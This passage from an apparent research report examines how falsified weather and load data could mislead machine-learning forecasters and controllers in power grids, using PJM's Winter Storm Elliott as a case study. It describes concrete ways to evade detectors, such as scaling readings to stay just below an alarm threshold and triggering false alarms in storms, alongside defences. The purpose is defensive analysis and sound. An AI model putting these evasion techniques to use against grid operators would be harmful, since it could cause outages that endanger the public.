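$$\bar{T}=w_1T_1+w_2T_2+w_3T_3$$

An attacker who changes the first supplier's temperature by $\delta$ moves the average by only $w_1\delta$. With three equally weighted suppliers, moving the average by 4°F, the limit in the main Swiss experiment, would take a false change of 12°F. Anyone comparing the suppliers should notice that one is so far from the other two.

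Averaging forecasts doesn't remove the effect of a false one. If two suppliers predict 30°F and a third falsely predicts 18°F, the average is 26°F, while the median, the middle value, is still 30°F. Weighting suppliers by past accuracy doesn't help on the first day of an attack either, because a supplier that has been accurate until then keeps its full weight.

Using a second supplier protects the operator only if the suppliers use separate weather forecasts. Running several demand models doesn't add to this protection, since they all receive the same averaged forecast. The Swiss load studies didn't include a second supplier, so they don't show how much one would have reduced the damage.

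### Checking whether the data are plausible

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC recommends setting acceptable ranges for a model's inputs. A range check can catch a misplaced decimal point or a sensor stuck at zero, but not a temperature that is wrong by 4°F on an ordinary day.

Operators can't simply make the ranges narrower, as Winter Storm Elliott showed. PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included nothing as cold as the storm, and the temperature drop on December 23 was one of the largest ever recorded in PJM's region. A check that discarded everything outside the training range would have thrown away correct data when PJM most needed it. Having the check alert a forecaster is safer, though the model would still be predicting demand in conditions its training data didn't cover.

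If an attacker hid a cold snap, the false temperatures would look more normal than the true ones, so they would easily pass the range check.

### Forecasters who adjust the result

Each day, PJM's staff review the weather and the forecasting models' recent errors, adjust the models' output for known biases, and agree on the next day's forecast with the dispatchers. They take extra care over holidays, when closed schools and businesses make demand harder to predict.

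The table shows how the forecasts for Elliott changed:

| Peak demand (MW) | December 23 | December 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on December 22, before adjustment | 124,600 | 124,000 |
| Final forecast | 126,968 | 121,723 |
| Actual | 136,010 | 131,113 |
| Final error | 6.6% too low | 7.2% too low |

The actual figures include demand that customers cut at PJM's request. Elsewhere, PJM gives the December 24 evening peak as about 136,000 MW, which would make the second error larger.

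The staff's adjustment removed about a fifth of the error in the December 23 forecast, but the final forecast for December 24 was about 2,300 MW less accurate than the preliminary one. While staff were preparing it on December 23, demand was running below that day's forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so. Then the cold front moved in, and demand climbed all day. Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance in the storm lists a forecast made at 05:45 on December 23 for 08:00 the next day that was 8.62% too low.

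Past experience may have contributed to the mistake, because PJM had tended to forecast too much demand over the winter holidays and had changed its methods to correct this. A low average error over a month is weak evidence of how forecasts will perform in extreme weather. Articles listed on RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page report that PJM's forecasts of hourly peaks had an average error of just 1.17% in November 2025, but that its forecasts were too high during a storm in late January 2026.

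Staff may also struggle to spot a false forecast that fits their expectations. In the week of Elliott, a forecast of low holiday demand would have seemed reasonable. An attacker might also be able to exploit staff corrections by raising forecasts for several weeks, until staff got used to lowering them, and then stopping. No study described so far tests trained forecasters, so it is unknown how often they would notice a forecast that an attacker had lowered by 7%. Researchers could measure this by showing forecasters a mix of genuine and altered forecasts.

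### Why a 9,000 MW error didn't cause a blackout

Before December 23, PJM expected to have far more capacity than it needed:

| Capacity for December 23 | MW |
|---|---|
| Committed for energy in the day-ahead market | 133,165 |
| Spare output on committed plants | 5,474 |
| Added after the day-ahead market | 3,168 |
| Quick-start turbines available but not committed | about 16,000 |
| Total | about 158,000 |

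The total exceeded the forecast peak by about 31,000 MW, or 24%. Demand was 9,000 MW higher than forecast, and generator outages grew by almost 20,000 MW between early morning and the evening peak, which left a margin of roughly 2,000 MW. This calculation is rough because it ignores exports and assumes that all the other plants could run as planned. But it suggests that PJM could have coped comfortably with the forecast error if the generators had worked.

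The operator in the Swiss simulations had much less margin, with a 3% reserve and no quick-start plants. But most of PJM's margin came from outside its formal reserve. PJM was required to hold only 1,667 MW of synchronised reserve (resources already connected and able to respond quickly), about 1.2% of the peak. That can cover the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not a 9,000 MW forecast error. An operator with the same reserve rule and fewer idle turbines would be much more vulnerable to a false forecast.

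PJM's two-stage process for committing plants is another safeguard. The day-ahead market first commits plants to meet the demand bid in by buyers and virtual traders. PJM then runs a second calculation, the Reliability Assessment Commitment, using its own load forecast. If the market hasn't committed enough plants to cover that forecast plus reserves, PJM adds more.

PJM commits power plants in two stages, first through a market that relies on buyers' forecasts and then using its own forecast. An attacker who lowered only PJM's forecast would mainly affect the second stage, which added 3,168 MW for December 23, and the plants already committed through the market would still run. If the attacker instead lowered one utility's forecast, PJM's calculation could make up the shortage. In the Swiss studies, by contrast, the falsified forecasts determined the whole schedule. PJM's two-stage process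 offers much less protection if buyers and PJM rely on the same false weather forecast.

### When it is too late to start another plant

PJM can rerun the commitment calculation as new forecasts arrive, but each hour of delay leaves fewer plants to choose from. By the evening of December 23, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants could no longer be ready in time. Another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance, and PJM could recall those plants only with 72 hours' notice. PJM had not called on either group earlier because it expected a large surplus, and a falsely low demand forecast could create the same expectation.

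The second stage can also fail, as it did in California. The state's grid operator ordered rotating power cuts on August 14 and 15, 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States. In a root cause analysis published in January 2021, the operator and two state agencies blamed the extreme heat, planning that had not kept up with the loss of solar power in the early evening, and practices in the day-ahead market.

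On both days, buyers had scheduled over 3,000 MW less demand for the peak hour than occurred. The operator's own forecast was much closer, and its second commitment stage should have used that forecast to reveal the shortage. But a flaw in the process hid the shortage and made it look as though California could support more exports.

### Data that operators take on trust

During Elliott, false information about supply did more harm than errors in the load forecast. PJM's software schedules plants using data from their owners on whether each plant can run and how quickly it can start. In 92% of forced outages, owners told PJM less than an hour ahead or after the plant had failed. By the morning peak on December 24, about 47,000 MW was unavailable. The forced outage rate was 24%, compared with a historical winter average of about 4.7%. PJM attributes most of the outages to mechanical problems,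 freezing and gas shortages.

Customers paid to cut their demand also cut it by much less than PJM had expected. On December 23, the companies that manage these customers estimated that the customers could cut 4,336 MW, but they cut about 1,100 MW. On December 24, PJM expected cuts of about 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW.

An attacker could target the operator's information about supply instead of its demand forecast. Overstating available capacity by 9,000 MW leaves the same shortfall as understating demand by 9,000 MW. Protecting only the machine-learning model would not prevent this attack.

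The storm also showed that an owner's confirmation doesn't guarantee that a plant will run. Before the winter, 99% of generator owners told PJM that they had completed its cold-weather checklist or an equivalent. But of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had a forced outage. PJM already recommended that owners test idle plants before winter, and it suggested making the tests compulsory. A test run can reveal that an availability figure is wrong, whether the cause is a frozen valve, a careless owner or a falsified record.

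PJM and its members adopted all 30 of the report's recommendations as action items, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024). PJM also brought in an independent party to examine its load forecasting and began reviewing when it should schedule more reserve.

### Line limits and the loss of one element

Before sending instructions to generators, dispatch software checks the schedule against the limits of lines and plants. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each important line or generator to see whether the remaining equipment would overload. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 MW each and are carrying 60 MW each. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 MW, so the operator must reduce the flow in advance.

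During Winter Storm Elliott, limits of this kind restricted how much power PJM could send to its southern neighbours, partly because of the load on a transformer and partly because losing another grid element could have made the flow between two regions unsafe.

A false load forecast can distort these checks the day before, when they depend on predicted demand. Closer to real time, they use an estimate of the grid's condition based on meter readings, so the false forecast no longer affects them directly. An attacker would then have to falsify the readings, as in the five-bus market example.

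Contingency analysis is also limited to the failures that engineers choose to study. PJM's assessment for the winter of 2022–23 included unusually high demand, the loss of several transmission elements and a gas pipeline disruption, and PJM found enough generation in every case. Winter Storm Elliott then caused around 200 generating units to trip, along with many failures to start. Operators could add a badly wrong forecast to these studies and work out which plants they would need to keep available, without knowing how an attacker might cause the error.

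### The last hours before load shedding

Frequency control compensates for an imbalance between supply and demand, whatever its cause. Operators track the imbalance partly through the area control error, which compares a region's supply with its demand and its scheduled exchanges with neighbours. A large negative value means the region is producing too little.

On December 23, PJM started using its synchronised reserve at 16:17 and kept using it for almost two hours. A large generator tripped shortly before 17:00, and PJM took 15 minutes and 52 seconds to recover, exceeding the 15-minute limit in NERC's standard. At about 17:34, PJM's area control error fell to nearly −3,000 MW. PJM used its synchronised reserve five times in two days, each time for more than ten minutes, although the reserve is meant for short emergencies.

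PJM's emergency manual lets dispatchers choose the order of their responses. On the evening of December 23, they took several steps to avoid load shedding:

- They borrowed up to 1,500 MW of shared reserves from northeastern neighbours.
- They asked generators to exceed their normal maximum output, which added about 2,300 MW.
- They called for the paid reductions in customers' demand.
- They cut exports.

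PJM's operators rejected the more drastic option of ordering all available generation to full output at once, which could have worsened strain on the network and emptied the reservoirs of pumped-storage plants. These plants generate power by releasing water pumped uphill earlier. PJM was already short of this stored energy because it had no spare power to refill the reservoirs before the morning peak on December 24.

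At 07:30 that morning, PJM told transmission companies to be ready to cut customers' power. It did not need to cut power in the end, nor did it need the one milder step it had left, which was to lower the voltage slightly so that equipment would draw less power. That step would have reduced demand by about 1.3%.

Some of PJM's neighbours did have to shed load. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) investigated blackouts at two jointly operated utilities, LG&E and KU, and lists curtailed imports among the causes, along with failures at the utilities' own generators. The utilities had never before ordered load shedding in an energy emergency. PJM sent power to Kentucky during the blackouts and says that more customers would otherwise have been cut off. But when an operator cuts exports to protect its own region, it can make a neighbour's shortage worse.

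Operators across the southeastern United States shed a total of more than 5,400 MW of load, at different times, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). It was the largest controlled load shedding recorded in the eastern grid.

Load shedding usually protects the grid from a wider collapse, but it can be deadly for customers. During the Texas storm of February 2021, some people had no electricity for up to four days in freezing weather. FERC and NERC cite estimates ranging from 200 to more than 800 deaths connected to those outages. An attacker who wants to cause outages can therefore succeed even when load shedding prevents equipment damage.

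### Trusting a forecast too much or too little

People often accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Staff are less likely to question a forecast that has been right for months, especially when they are busy. NERC's white paper warns about this and advises operators to "trust but verify".

Checking a demand forecast works only if the check uses information the attacker hasn't altered. Suppose tomorrow's forecast temperatures match last Tuesday's, but the model predicts 10% less demand. Comparing the two days would reveal a problem with the model. But if someone has falsified tomorrow's temperatures, the low demand forecast may match past days with similar temperatures. Staff would then need to compare the temperatures with another supplier's forecast.

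During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's staff questioned the models' forecasts and changed them, which helped on one day and apparently made things worse on the next. Elliott is therefore not a clear case of automation bias. Human review is useful when people have information the model lacks, but their expectations can also be wrong.

For the opposite problem, the distrust of unexplained results that slows adoption at ERCOT, one possible remedy is explainable AI, a group of methods for showing which inputs influenced an output. One such method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. For a simple linear model with independent inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

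$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight for that input, $x_i$ is its current value and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average.

This could expose a single false reading that moves a forecast by 240 MW. It would be less useful in the earlier example, where the attacker changes each of 24 hourly temperatures by one degree. Each change would account for only 10 MW, so no hour would stand out. The explanation would also describe the model's calculation correctly without showing that the temperatures were false.

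### What cyber agencies recommend

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US agency that co-led the work, sets out four principles:

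1. Understand AI's risks, and train staff to check its outputs and work without it.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool, and control how suppliers use the operator's data.
3. Establish clear responsibilities, and test AI away from live equipment first.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guidance is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure in general, not just power grids. New York's binding reporting rule requires utilities to disclose their use of AI but not to adopt these protections.

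One recommendation is that operators set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI when performance becomes unacceptable. This helps when a poisoned forecasting model produces the same error on every hot day. It is less useful against a false forecast for tomorrow, because operators cannot measure the error until they know tomorrow's actual demand. They could get an earlier warning by running a simple conventional forecast alongside the AI model and investigating large differences. To reveal a false temperature, the two forecasts would need weather data from separate sources.

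CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access back in. This makes it harder for someone who has taken over the AI system to reach grid equipment, but it doesn't stop false weather data from entering the forecaster or a person from acting on the resulting forecast. They recommend logging the system's inputs and outputs too, which would help investigators reconstruct what happened.

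The guidance is more cautious about software that acts by itself, and recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Human approval is most useful when operators have enough time and independent information to reject the advice, so it is unlikely to provide much protection if they must approve a new instruction every few seconds.

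Warnings can also become too frequent to be useful. The agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose a detector checks a new load forecast every hour and wrongly flags 1% of them. It will raise about 88 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once in ten years, staff will investigate nearly 900 false alarms for each real attack, and may have stopped taking the alarms seriously by the time the attack happens.

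## How well can forecasting models be hardened?

Training a forecaster on falsified data can remove most of the damage from an attack, but it works best on models that overreact to small changes, and it often makes forecasts slightly worse on ordinary days. Detectors catch most of the attacks in published tests, but few researchers have tested them against an attacker who designs the false data to get past them. A detector that rejects genuine readings in a storm can also cause the kind of shortage an attacker would want.

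### Training on altered data

Adversarial training, which helped a grid controller survive attacks for longer, also works on forecasters. At each training step, software looks for the most damaging change to each example that the perturbation budget allows, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered data. Heinrich and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

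In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the error $L$ as large as possible. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters $\theta$ that keep the average of these worst errors small ($\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training data). The correct answer $y$ stays the same, so the model learns to give much the same forecast for a slightly different weather map. The software has to recompute the changes at every training step because each adjustment to the model shifts its weak points.

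Heinrich and colleagues trained both of their wind forecasters this way. Tang (2021), in *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, did the same with a neural network that predicts sunlight every 15 minutes at a solar plant in Zhejiang, China. The attacker there could change each input by 1% of its range. The table gives root mean square errors, as a percentage of capacity for wind and in watts per square metre for sunlight:

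| Forecaster | True data, ordinary training | True data, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.90 | 13.24 | 15.30 | 14.99 |
| Germany's wind | 5.24 | 6.22 | 46.18 | 7.77 |
| Zhejiang sunlight | 22.4 | 56.1 | 94.2 | 63.7 |

The German model gained so much from training because it had been overreacting to changes of half a metre per second in wind speed. The single-farm models already responded to wind roughly as a turbine would, so there was little for training to correct.

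The value of adversarial training depends on how often attacks happen. For the German model, it adds about 11 to the squared error in an ordinary hour and removes about 2,070 in an attacked one. If the harm from an error grows with its square, the training is worthwhile once attacks affect roughly 0.5% of hours, or two days a year. For the single-wind-farm model, attacks would have to affect almost half of all hours. An operator who fears one disastrous day more than many small errors might still accept the lower accuracy in ordinary hours. Even after adversarial training, the attack still steered the German model's forecast toward a chosen shape on some test days.

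Tang's result involves a much worse trade-off. Training cut the error under attack by 32%, but it raised the error on true data by 150% over the full year. On true data, the hardened model had a larger error than the original model had under a simpler attack in its test week (49.7 watts per square metre). The experiment also seems to have let the attacker alter the date and time, which an operator always knows. Some of the attacked forecasts fell below zero, which is impossible for sunlight, so replacing negative values with zero would have removed part of the error without making forecasts from true data less accurate.

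A later study, *FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), predicted a solar installation's output from photographs of the sky. The strongest attack roughly tripled the original model's error. After adversarial training with a mixture of two attacks, errors stayed within about 0.06 kilowatts of normal, both on unaltered images and under those attacks. The normal error on sunny days was about 0.39 kilowatts.

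Tusher and colleagues also tried two attacks that they hadn't used in training, though both were closely related to the ones they had. One raised the error on sunny days by about 40%. The other made forecasts on cloudy days slightly more accurate, which suggests that it was a weak test. The test set covered only ten sunny and ten cloudy days.

An attacker can also block data instead of falsifying them, which takes less access and looks like an equipment fault. Xu and Teng (2023) tested this in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, using a model that forecasts a city's hourly demand and fills each missing weather value with either zero or the historical average. The model's six weather inputs give 64 possible combinations to block, and Xu and Teng found the most damaging one with the same kind of exact calculation that produces certificates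 for learned solvers. Blocking three inputs was usually enough to do the maximum damage.

Training against the worst combination of missing data more than halved the shift in the forecast in most tests, but raised the average error on true data from 6.07% to about 6.9%. Because the operator can see that data are missing, a simpler defence might be to fill the gap with the last weather forecast that arrived. Xu and Teng don't test how much of the problem would remain.

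### Detecting and repairing suspect data

An operator can also leave the forecaster unchanged and screen its inputs. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system for this. A detector at a local control centre accepts or rejects each batch of past demand readings, and a repair program cleans the rejected ones. A language model then searches equipment logs for signs of an attack at a virtual power plant, a business that pools many small generators, batteries and customers to trade their power as one.

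The detector can't compare the forecast with future demand, so it tests the forecaster on readings it already has. It withholds the later readings, has the forecaster predict them from the earlier ones, and measures the error. Six small neural networks each process one kind of evidence, such as the size of this error or the shape of the forecast, and a seventh combines their outputs. If a batch looks suspicious, the system also smooths it or splits it into alternate readings and checks it again, because an attack that depends on a precise pattern may stop working once the pattern changes. Reinforcement learning trains all seven networks together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and extra computing time.

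Repair starts by separating slow trends in the readings from rapid fluctuations. The program then shrinks each fluctuation $c$ according to

$$c\ \rightarrow\ \operatorname{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0)$$

so small fluctuations disappear and large ones lose $\lambda$ of their size. To choose $\lambda$ at each timescale, the program finds the most similar batch among up to 10,000 clean ones from the same customer or region and picks the values that bring the repaired batch closest to it. If nothing in the history is similar enough, the program makes no repair, and the system uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

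Shi and colleagues tested the detector on 256-hour batches of hourly data from 12 PJM regions or companies, from Romania, and from individual electricity customers. One attack queried the forecaster to find damaging changes, and the other used a generator of realistic anomalies that wasn't designed as an attack. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, the best version of the detector scored at least 0.92 in all six combinations of data and attack. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. An ordinary neural network given the same evidence scored 0.951 overall, against 0.965 for the best version, so the choice of evidence probably matters more than the reinforcement learning.

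The repairs were less successful. The table compares forecasts from two models, TimeLLM and TimesFM, with the forecasts that each would have made from true readings. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and a flat line at the average of the correct forecast would score 1:

| Data and attack | TimeLLM, attacked | TimeLLM, repaired | TimesFM, attacked | TimesFM, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, queries | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
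| Romania, queries | 1.19 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| PJM, anomalies | 10.42 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Romania, anomalies | 5.42 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The best result, an 89% reduction for TimeLLM on PJM data, still leaves a forecast no better than a flat line. Repaired forecasts for individual customers were far worse, perhaps partly because the score grows very large when a customer's demand barely changes. The scores compare repaired forecasts with another forecast rather than with actual demand, so they don't show how accurate the repaired forecasts were. TimeLLM, which worked best with the detector, was also the easier model to disrupt in all four rows.

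Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and never more than 14.5. The researchers aimed to stay under 16 milliseconds, a limit taken from a standard for messages within substations. An hourly load forecast allows far more time, so an operator could run slower and more thorough checks.

The audit used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search 30 days of simulated grid logs. It was given the four types of attack to look for and had to cite a real log entry for every suspicion. It found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms, while a set of fixed rules found 11 and raised 8. It caught all 7 attacks that sent malicious commands to equipment, but only 2 of the 4 that manipulated measurements to mislead the control centre. The measurement attacks are closer to what a forecaster faces. The audit used different data and attacks from the detector tests, so the study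 does not trace any one false forecast through all three stages.

### Limiting how strongly a forecast can react

A forecasting model whose output can't move far in response to a small change in its input is hard to manipulate, but it may also miss real changes. Suppose demand rises by 10 MW for each extra degree, and an engineer limits the model's response to 6 MW per degree. A false change of two degrees then moves the forecast by 12 MW instead of 20 MW. But on a day that is ten degrees hotter than usual, the forecast is 40 MW too low.

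*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* examines where excessive reactions come from in one type of model. A state-space model keeps a running summary of the past, called its state, and updates it with every reading. In the simplest case,

$$s_{k+1}=a\,s_k+b\,u_k$$

where $s_k$ is the state, $u_k$ is the latest reading, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that the model learns. Each later step multiplies the effect of a false reading by $a$. The study's electricity forecaster reads 84 hours of data. If $a$ is 0.95, an error in the oldest reading shrinks to about 1% of its original effect by the end, but if $a$ is 1.05, it grows nearly sixtyfold. Similar growth can occur as the model extends its forecast further ahead. Keeping these factors below 1 is therefore a sensible design rule. The study supports it with a proof for a simplified model and a test on an artificial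 signal, but doesn't build an electricity forecaster that enforces it.

The researchers instead hardened their forecasters by fine-tuning, which here means further training on attacked data. Their attacks changed the readings step by step and stopped just before a detector would raise an alarm. The table shows average errors on three datasets from outside the power sector, each in its own units:

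| Data | True data, before | True data, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| US births | 379 | 366 | 380 | 367 |

River flow shows the largest improvement, but this is because the forecaster became more accurate in general. The extra error caused by the attack grew from 1.4 to 2.8. The attack on birth forecasts had almost no effect even before hardening. Only the traffic forecaster became noticeably less sensitive to attack, and its extra error fell by just 8%.

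For electricity, fine-tuning slightly improved accuracy on true data, but the study doesn't report the error under attack before fine-tuning, so the gain in robustness is unknown. After fine-tuning, a stealthy attack could still raise the average error from about 46 kilowatts to 225 with one detector and 108 with another. The researchers prefer the detector that allowed 225, because the attacker had to make larger changes for each kilowatt of error. An operator would probably prefer the other detector, because it allowed less than half the error and raised two or three false alarms a year instead of four or five a month.

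The study's attack that needs no access to the model's internals works by scaling. Because the forecaster is nearly linear, raising all past readings by 5% raises the forecast by about 5%. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold $\tau$ and can estimate the coming demand $y$ multiplies the readings by roughly

$$1\pm\frac{\tau-m}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $m$ is a small safety margin. The forecast is then wrong by almost as much as the detector tolerates. On all three datasets in the table, this simple scaling did more harm than the gradient attack, and on births it more than doubled the error. An attacker with full knowledge could have used the scaling too, so the gradient attack was clearly not the worst case. The researchers hardened their forecasters only against the gradient attack and don't report how the hardened versions cope with scaling.

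### Attackers who know about the defence

A fair test lets the attacker adapt to the defence. In Heinrich and colleagues' study, adversarial training passed part of this test against an attacker who had full knowledge of the forecaster and also pursued goals that didn't appear in training, such as a steadily rising forecast. But the perturbation budget was the same in training and testing, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker makes slightly larger changes than those used in training.

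Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their defence works but not its exact settings. Their experiments don't include such an attacker, because neither attack they test tries to fool the detector. An informed attacker might lower the demand readings gradually over several days, without rapid fluctuations, and the repair program would mostly treat the change as a real trend. The attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose. Adding crude noise to the readings as a cold front arrives might make the system discard them and assume that yesterday's demand will continue.

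The state-space study goes further and gives its attacker access to the forecaster, the detector and the alarm threshold. But its gradient attack simply stops when it is about to trigger the alarm and doesn't search for a way around it. Liang and colleagues' attack on wind forecasts would be a harder test because it balances damage against stealth from the start.

### False alarms in a storm

Shi and colleagues' best detector finds 96.2% of attacks and wrongly rejects 2.2% of clean data. Their tests contain about as many attacked batches as clean ones, but attacks would be rare in practice, so most alarms would be false. If one batch in a thousand were attacked, about 4% of alarms would be real.

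False alarms wouldn't be spread evenly over the year either. The hourly detector in the earlier example could reject true data in every hour of a three-day storm without exceeding its 88 false alarms a year. Raising the alarm threshold in bad weather would avoid this, but it would also let larger manipulations go undetected. That could be particularly risky for wind forecasts, since *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* cites research by Yang and co-authors that found wind models especially easy to attack at high wind speeds.

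Repair also works worst in unusual conditions. During rare events, Shi and colleagues' program removed 29% of the distortion in the readings, compared with 62% in normal conditions. Its repairs made the forecast worse in about 10% of cases, compared with 2% in normal conditions. For 45% of rejected batches, it found no similar history and fell back on persistence, which forecasts poorly when demand climbs as fast as it did during Winter Storm Elliott.

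In the earlier example with four generators, suppose the forecaster correctly predicts 1,000 MW on an exceptionally cold day. The detector rejects the readings as abnormal, so the operator uses the fallback forecast of 900 MW. With a 3% reserve, unit C stays off and the operator sheds 10 MW, as if an attacker had lowered the forecast.

As with a range check, the detector is safer if it alerts a forecaster than if it replaces the data automatically. An operator could also keep both forecasts and schedule enough plants for the higher one until someone has checked the readings. In the same example, that would cost $500 an hour plus a start-up whenever the higher forecast was wrong. An attacker could then waste money by pushing forecasts up, but could not cause a shortage by pushing them down. An operator with a battery can avoid this choice while its charge lasts.

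Neither Shi and colleagues nor the state-space study reports how often its detectors reject true data in extreme weather. Researchers could measure this without staging an attack by running the detectors on genuine records from storms such as Elliott and counting the false alarms.

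## Does AI-run operation widen or narrow what an attack can achieve?

The evidence that AI-run operation widens what an attack can achieve is clearest where a learned controller acts directly on false readings. In forecasting, how engineers fit a model to its data can matter more to an attack's effect than whether the model is a neural network. Methods borrowed from adversarial training can also reduce the damage from lost equipment, but the main study of this didn't test false data.

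A fair comparison gives the same attacker the same access to the same grid, and changes only whether a learned model is in use. It also has to count the days without an attack. If $c$ is the average cost of operation on true data, $h$ is the extra cost during an attack and $q$ is the share of time under attack, the overall average is

$$c+q\,h$$

A learned model can have a much larger $h$ than the method it replaces and still be worth using if its $c$ is lower and attacks are rare. Most attack studies compare a neural network under attack with the same network on true data, so they don't show how the older method would have performed under attack.

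### Controllers that received the same false readings

The voltage-control test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because it used the same attack on two learned controllers (PPO and A2C) and a controller based on a physical model. On the 6-bus grid, the attack raised the average penalty by 0.06 for the physical-model controller, 2.75 for A2C and 5.78 for PPO.

Both learned controllers had lower penalties than the physical model on true readings, so rare attacks wouldn't cancel their advantage. By the formula above, PPO becomes worse than the physical model once attacks take up about 9% of the time, and A2C once they take up about 13%. On the 39-bus grid, A2C only matched the physical model on true readings and PPO did worse, so neither had an advantage to offset its much higher penalties under attack.

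Those break-even points favor the learned controllers because real readings are never perfect. With random errors of the same size on the 6-bus grid, PPO's penalty was already more than four times the physical model's. The learned controllers also became erratic, which matters to an operator who has to plan for the worst hour. Under attack on the larger grid, the standard deviation of PPO's penalty was 12.5, compared with 0.9 for the physical model.

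When the attack aimed to overload one line, the physical model kept that line about three times as far from its limit as the learned controllers did on the small grid, and about twice as far on the larger one. Chen and colleagues don't report the margins without an attack, so some of the difference may come from how the controllers normally operate.

This single study covers one task on two small simulated grids, but it is still the best evidence that replacing a physical model with a learned one can increase the effect of the same false data.

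### Forecasters that learned from the same false records

Forecasting is harder to divide into "with AI" and "without AI" because even ordinary linear regression learns from past data. The useful comparison is between simple and flexible models.

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, a journal article from 2018, Luo, Hong and Fang multiplied randomly chosen load records by random factors, trained four kinds of model on the altered data, and forecast a full year ahead. Support vector regression, a machine-learning method that ignores small errors, was the most robust, followed closely by linear regression, then a neural network, and finally fuzzy interaction regression. The ranking did not separate older methods from newer ones.

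Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, took this further with data from the same 2012 forecasting competition. They trained five models on two years of hourly records, using the same 289 variables for each, and tested them on a third year of true data. The table shows the forecast error (MAPE) for four of them:

| Model | True records | 40% of records changed, by +25% on average | 70% of records changed, by +50% on average |
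|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 5.22% | 9.23% | 32.52% |
| L1 regression | 5.33% | 5.16% | 20.56% |
| Support vector regression | 6.31% | 6.39% | 19.77% |
| The researchers' weighted model | 5.38% | 5.28% | 9.58% |

Ordinary regression and L1 regression differ only in how they count errors during training. Ordinary regression squares each error, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. L1 regression counts each error in proportion to its size. If five similar hours all had a true load of 100 MW and an attacker raises two of the records to 150 MW, ordinary regression predicts the average, 120 MW, while L1 regression predicts the middle value, 100 MW.

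That protection fails when false records outnumber true ones. If the attacker raises three of the five records, the average is 130 MW but the middle value is 150 MW. In the study, L1 regression held up until somewhat more than half the records were false, because the changes varied in size and some lowered the load.

Changing records by similar amounts did more harm than changing them by widely varying amounts. With 70% of records changed by an average of +50%, L1 regression had an error of 31.8% when the changes were fairly uniform and 6.8% when they varied enormously. An attacker who shifted many records by a similar amount would also leave fewer odd-looking values for a screen to catch.

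Both benchmarks changed records at random, so neither tests an attacker who studies a particular model first. A simpler model might even help such an attacker, since Liang, He and Chen's shortcut for calculating poisoned data works best on linear regression. The 2022 study also leaves out neural networks. Together, the benchmarks support the limited conclusion that a utility can lose or gain a great deal of robustness without changing the type of model it uses.

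Findings on wind power are similar. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* compares six forecasting models when given simulated false data. A support vector machine was the most robust of the models that predict a single value, but no model stayed accurate under very strong attacks.

A customer who doesn't use an AI forecast may have no forecast. The factories in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* kept most of their savings under stealthy attacks, so they were still better off following a price forecast than running steadily without one.

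### Where AI gives an attacker more to work with

Oversensitivity is the reason with the strongest experimental support for thinking that AI-run operation widens what an attack can achieve. Small false changes in wind speed shifted the German wind forecasting model's output far more than they could have shifted a forecast based on a turbine's power curve. The single-farm models didn't overreact in this way, so the fault is specific to particular models, and engineers can test for it.

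Conventional load forecasts also use weather data from outside suppliers. AI therefore increases exposure to manipulated outside data only when it brings in data that the operator didn't use before, such as satellite images, customers' meter records or news reports.

AI-run operation can also put more steps between the false data and the decision. Kortmann and Cramer point out that their price forecaster relies on forecasts of demand, wind and sun, which often come from other machine-learning models. An attacker who misled one of those models could change a factory's production schedule without tampering with the factory or its price forecaster. Each new kind of forecast can also become a target. They cite an attack on forecasts of a grid's inertia that significantly raised operating costs.

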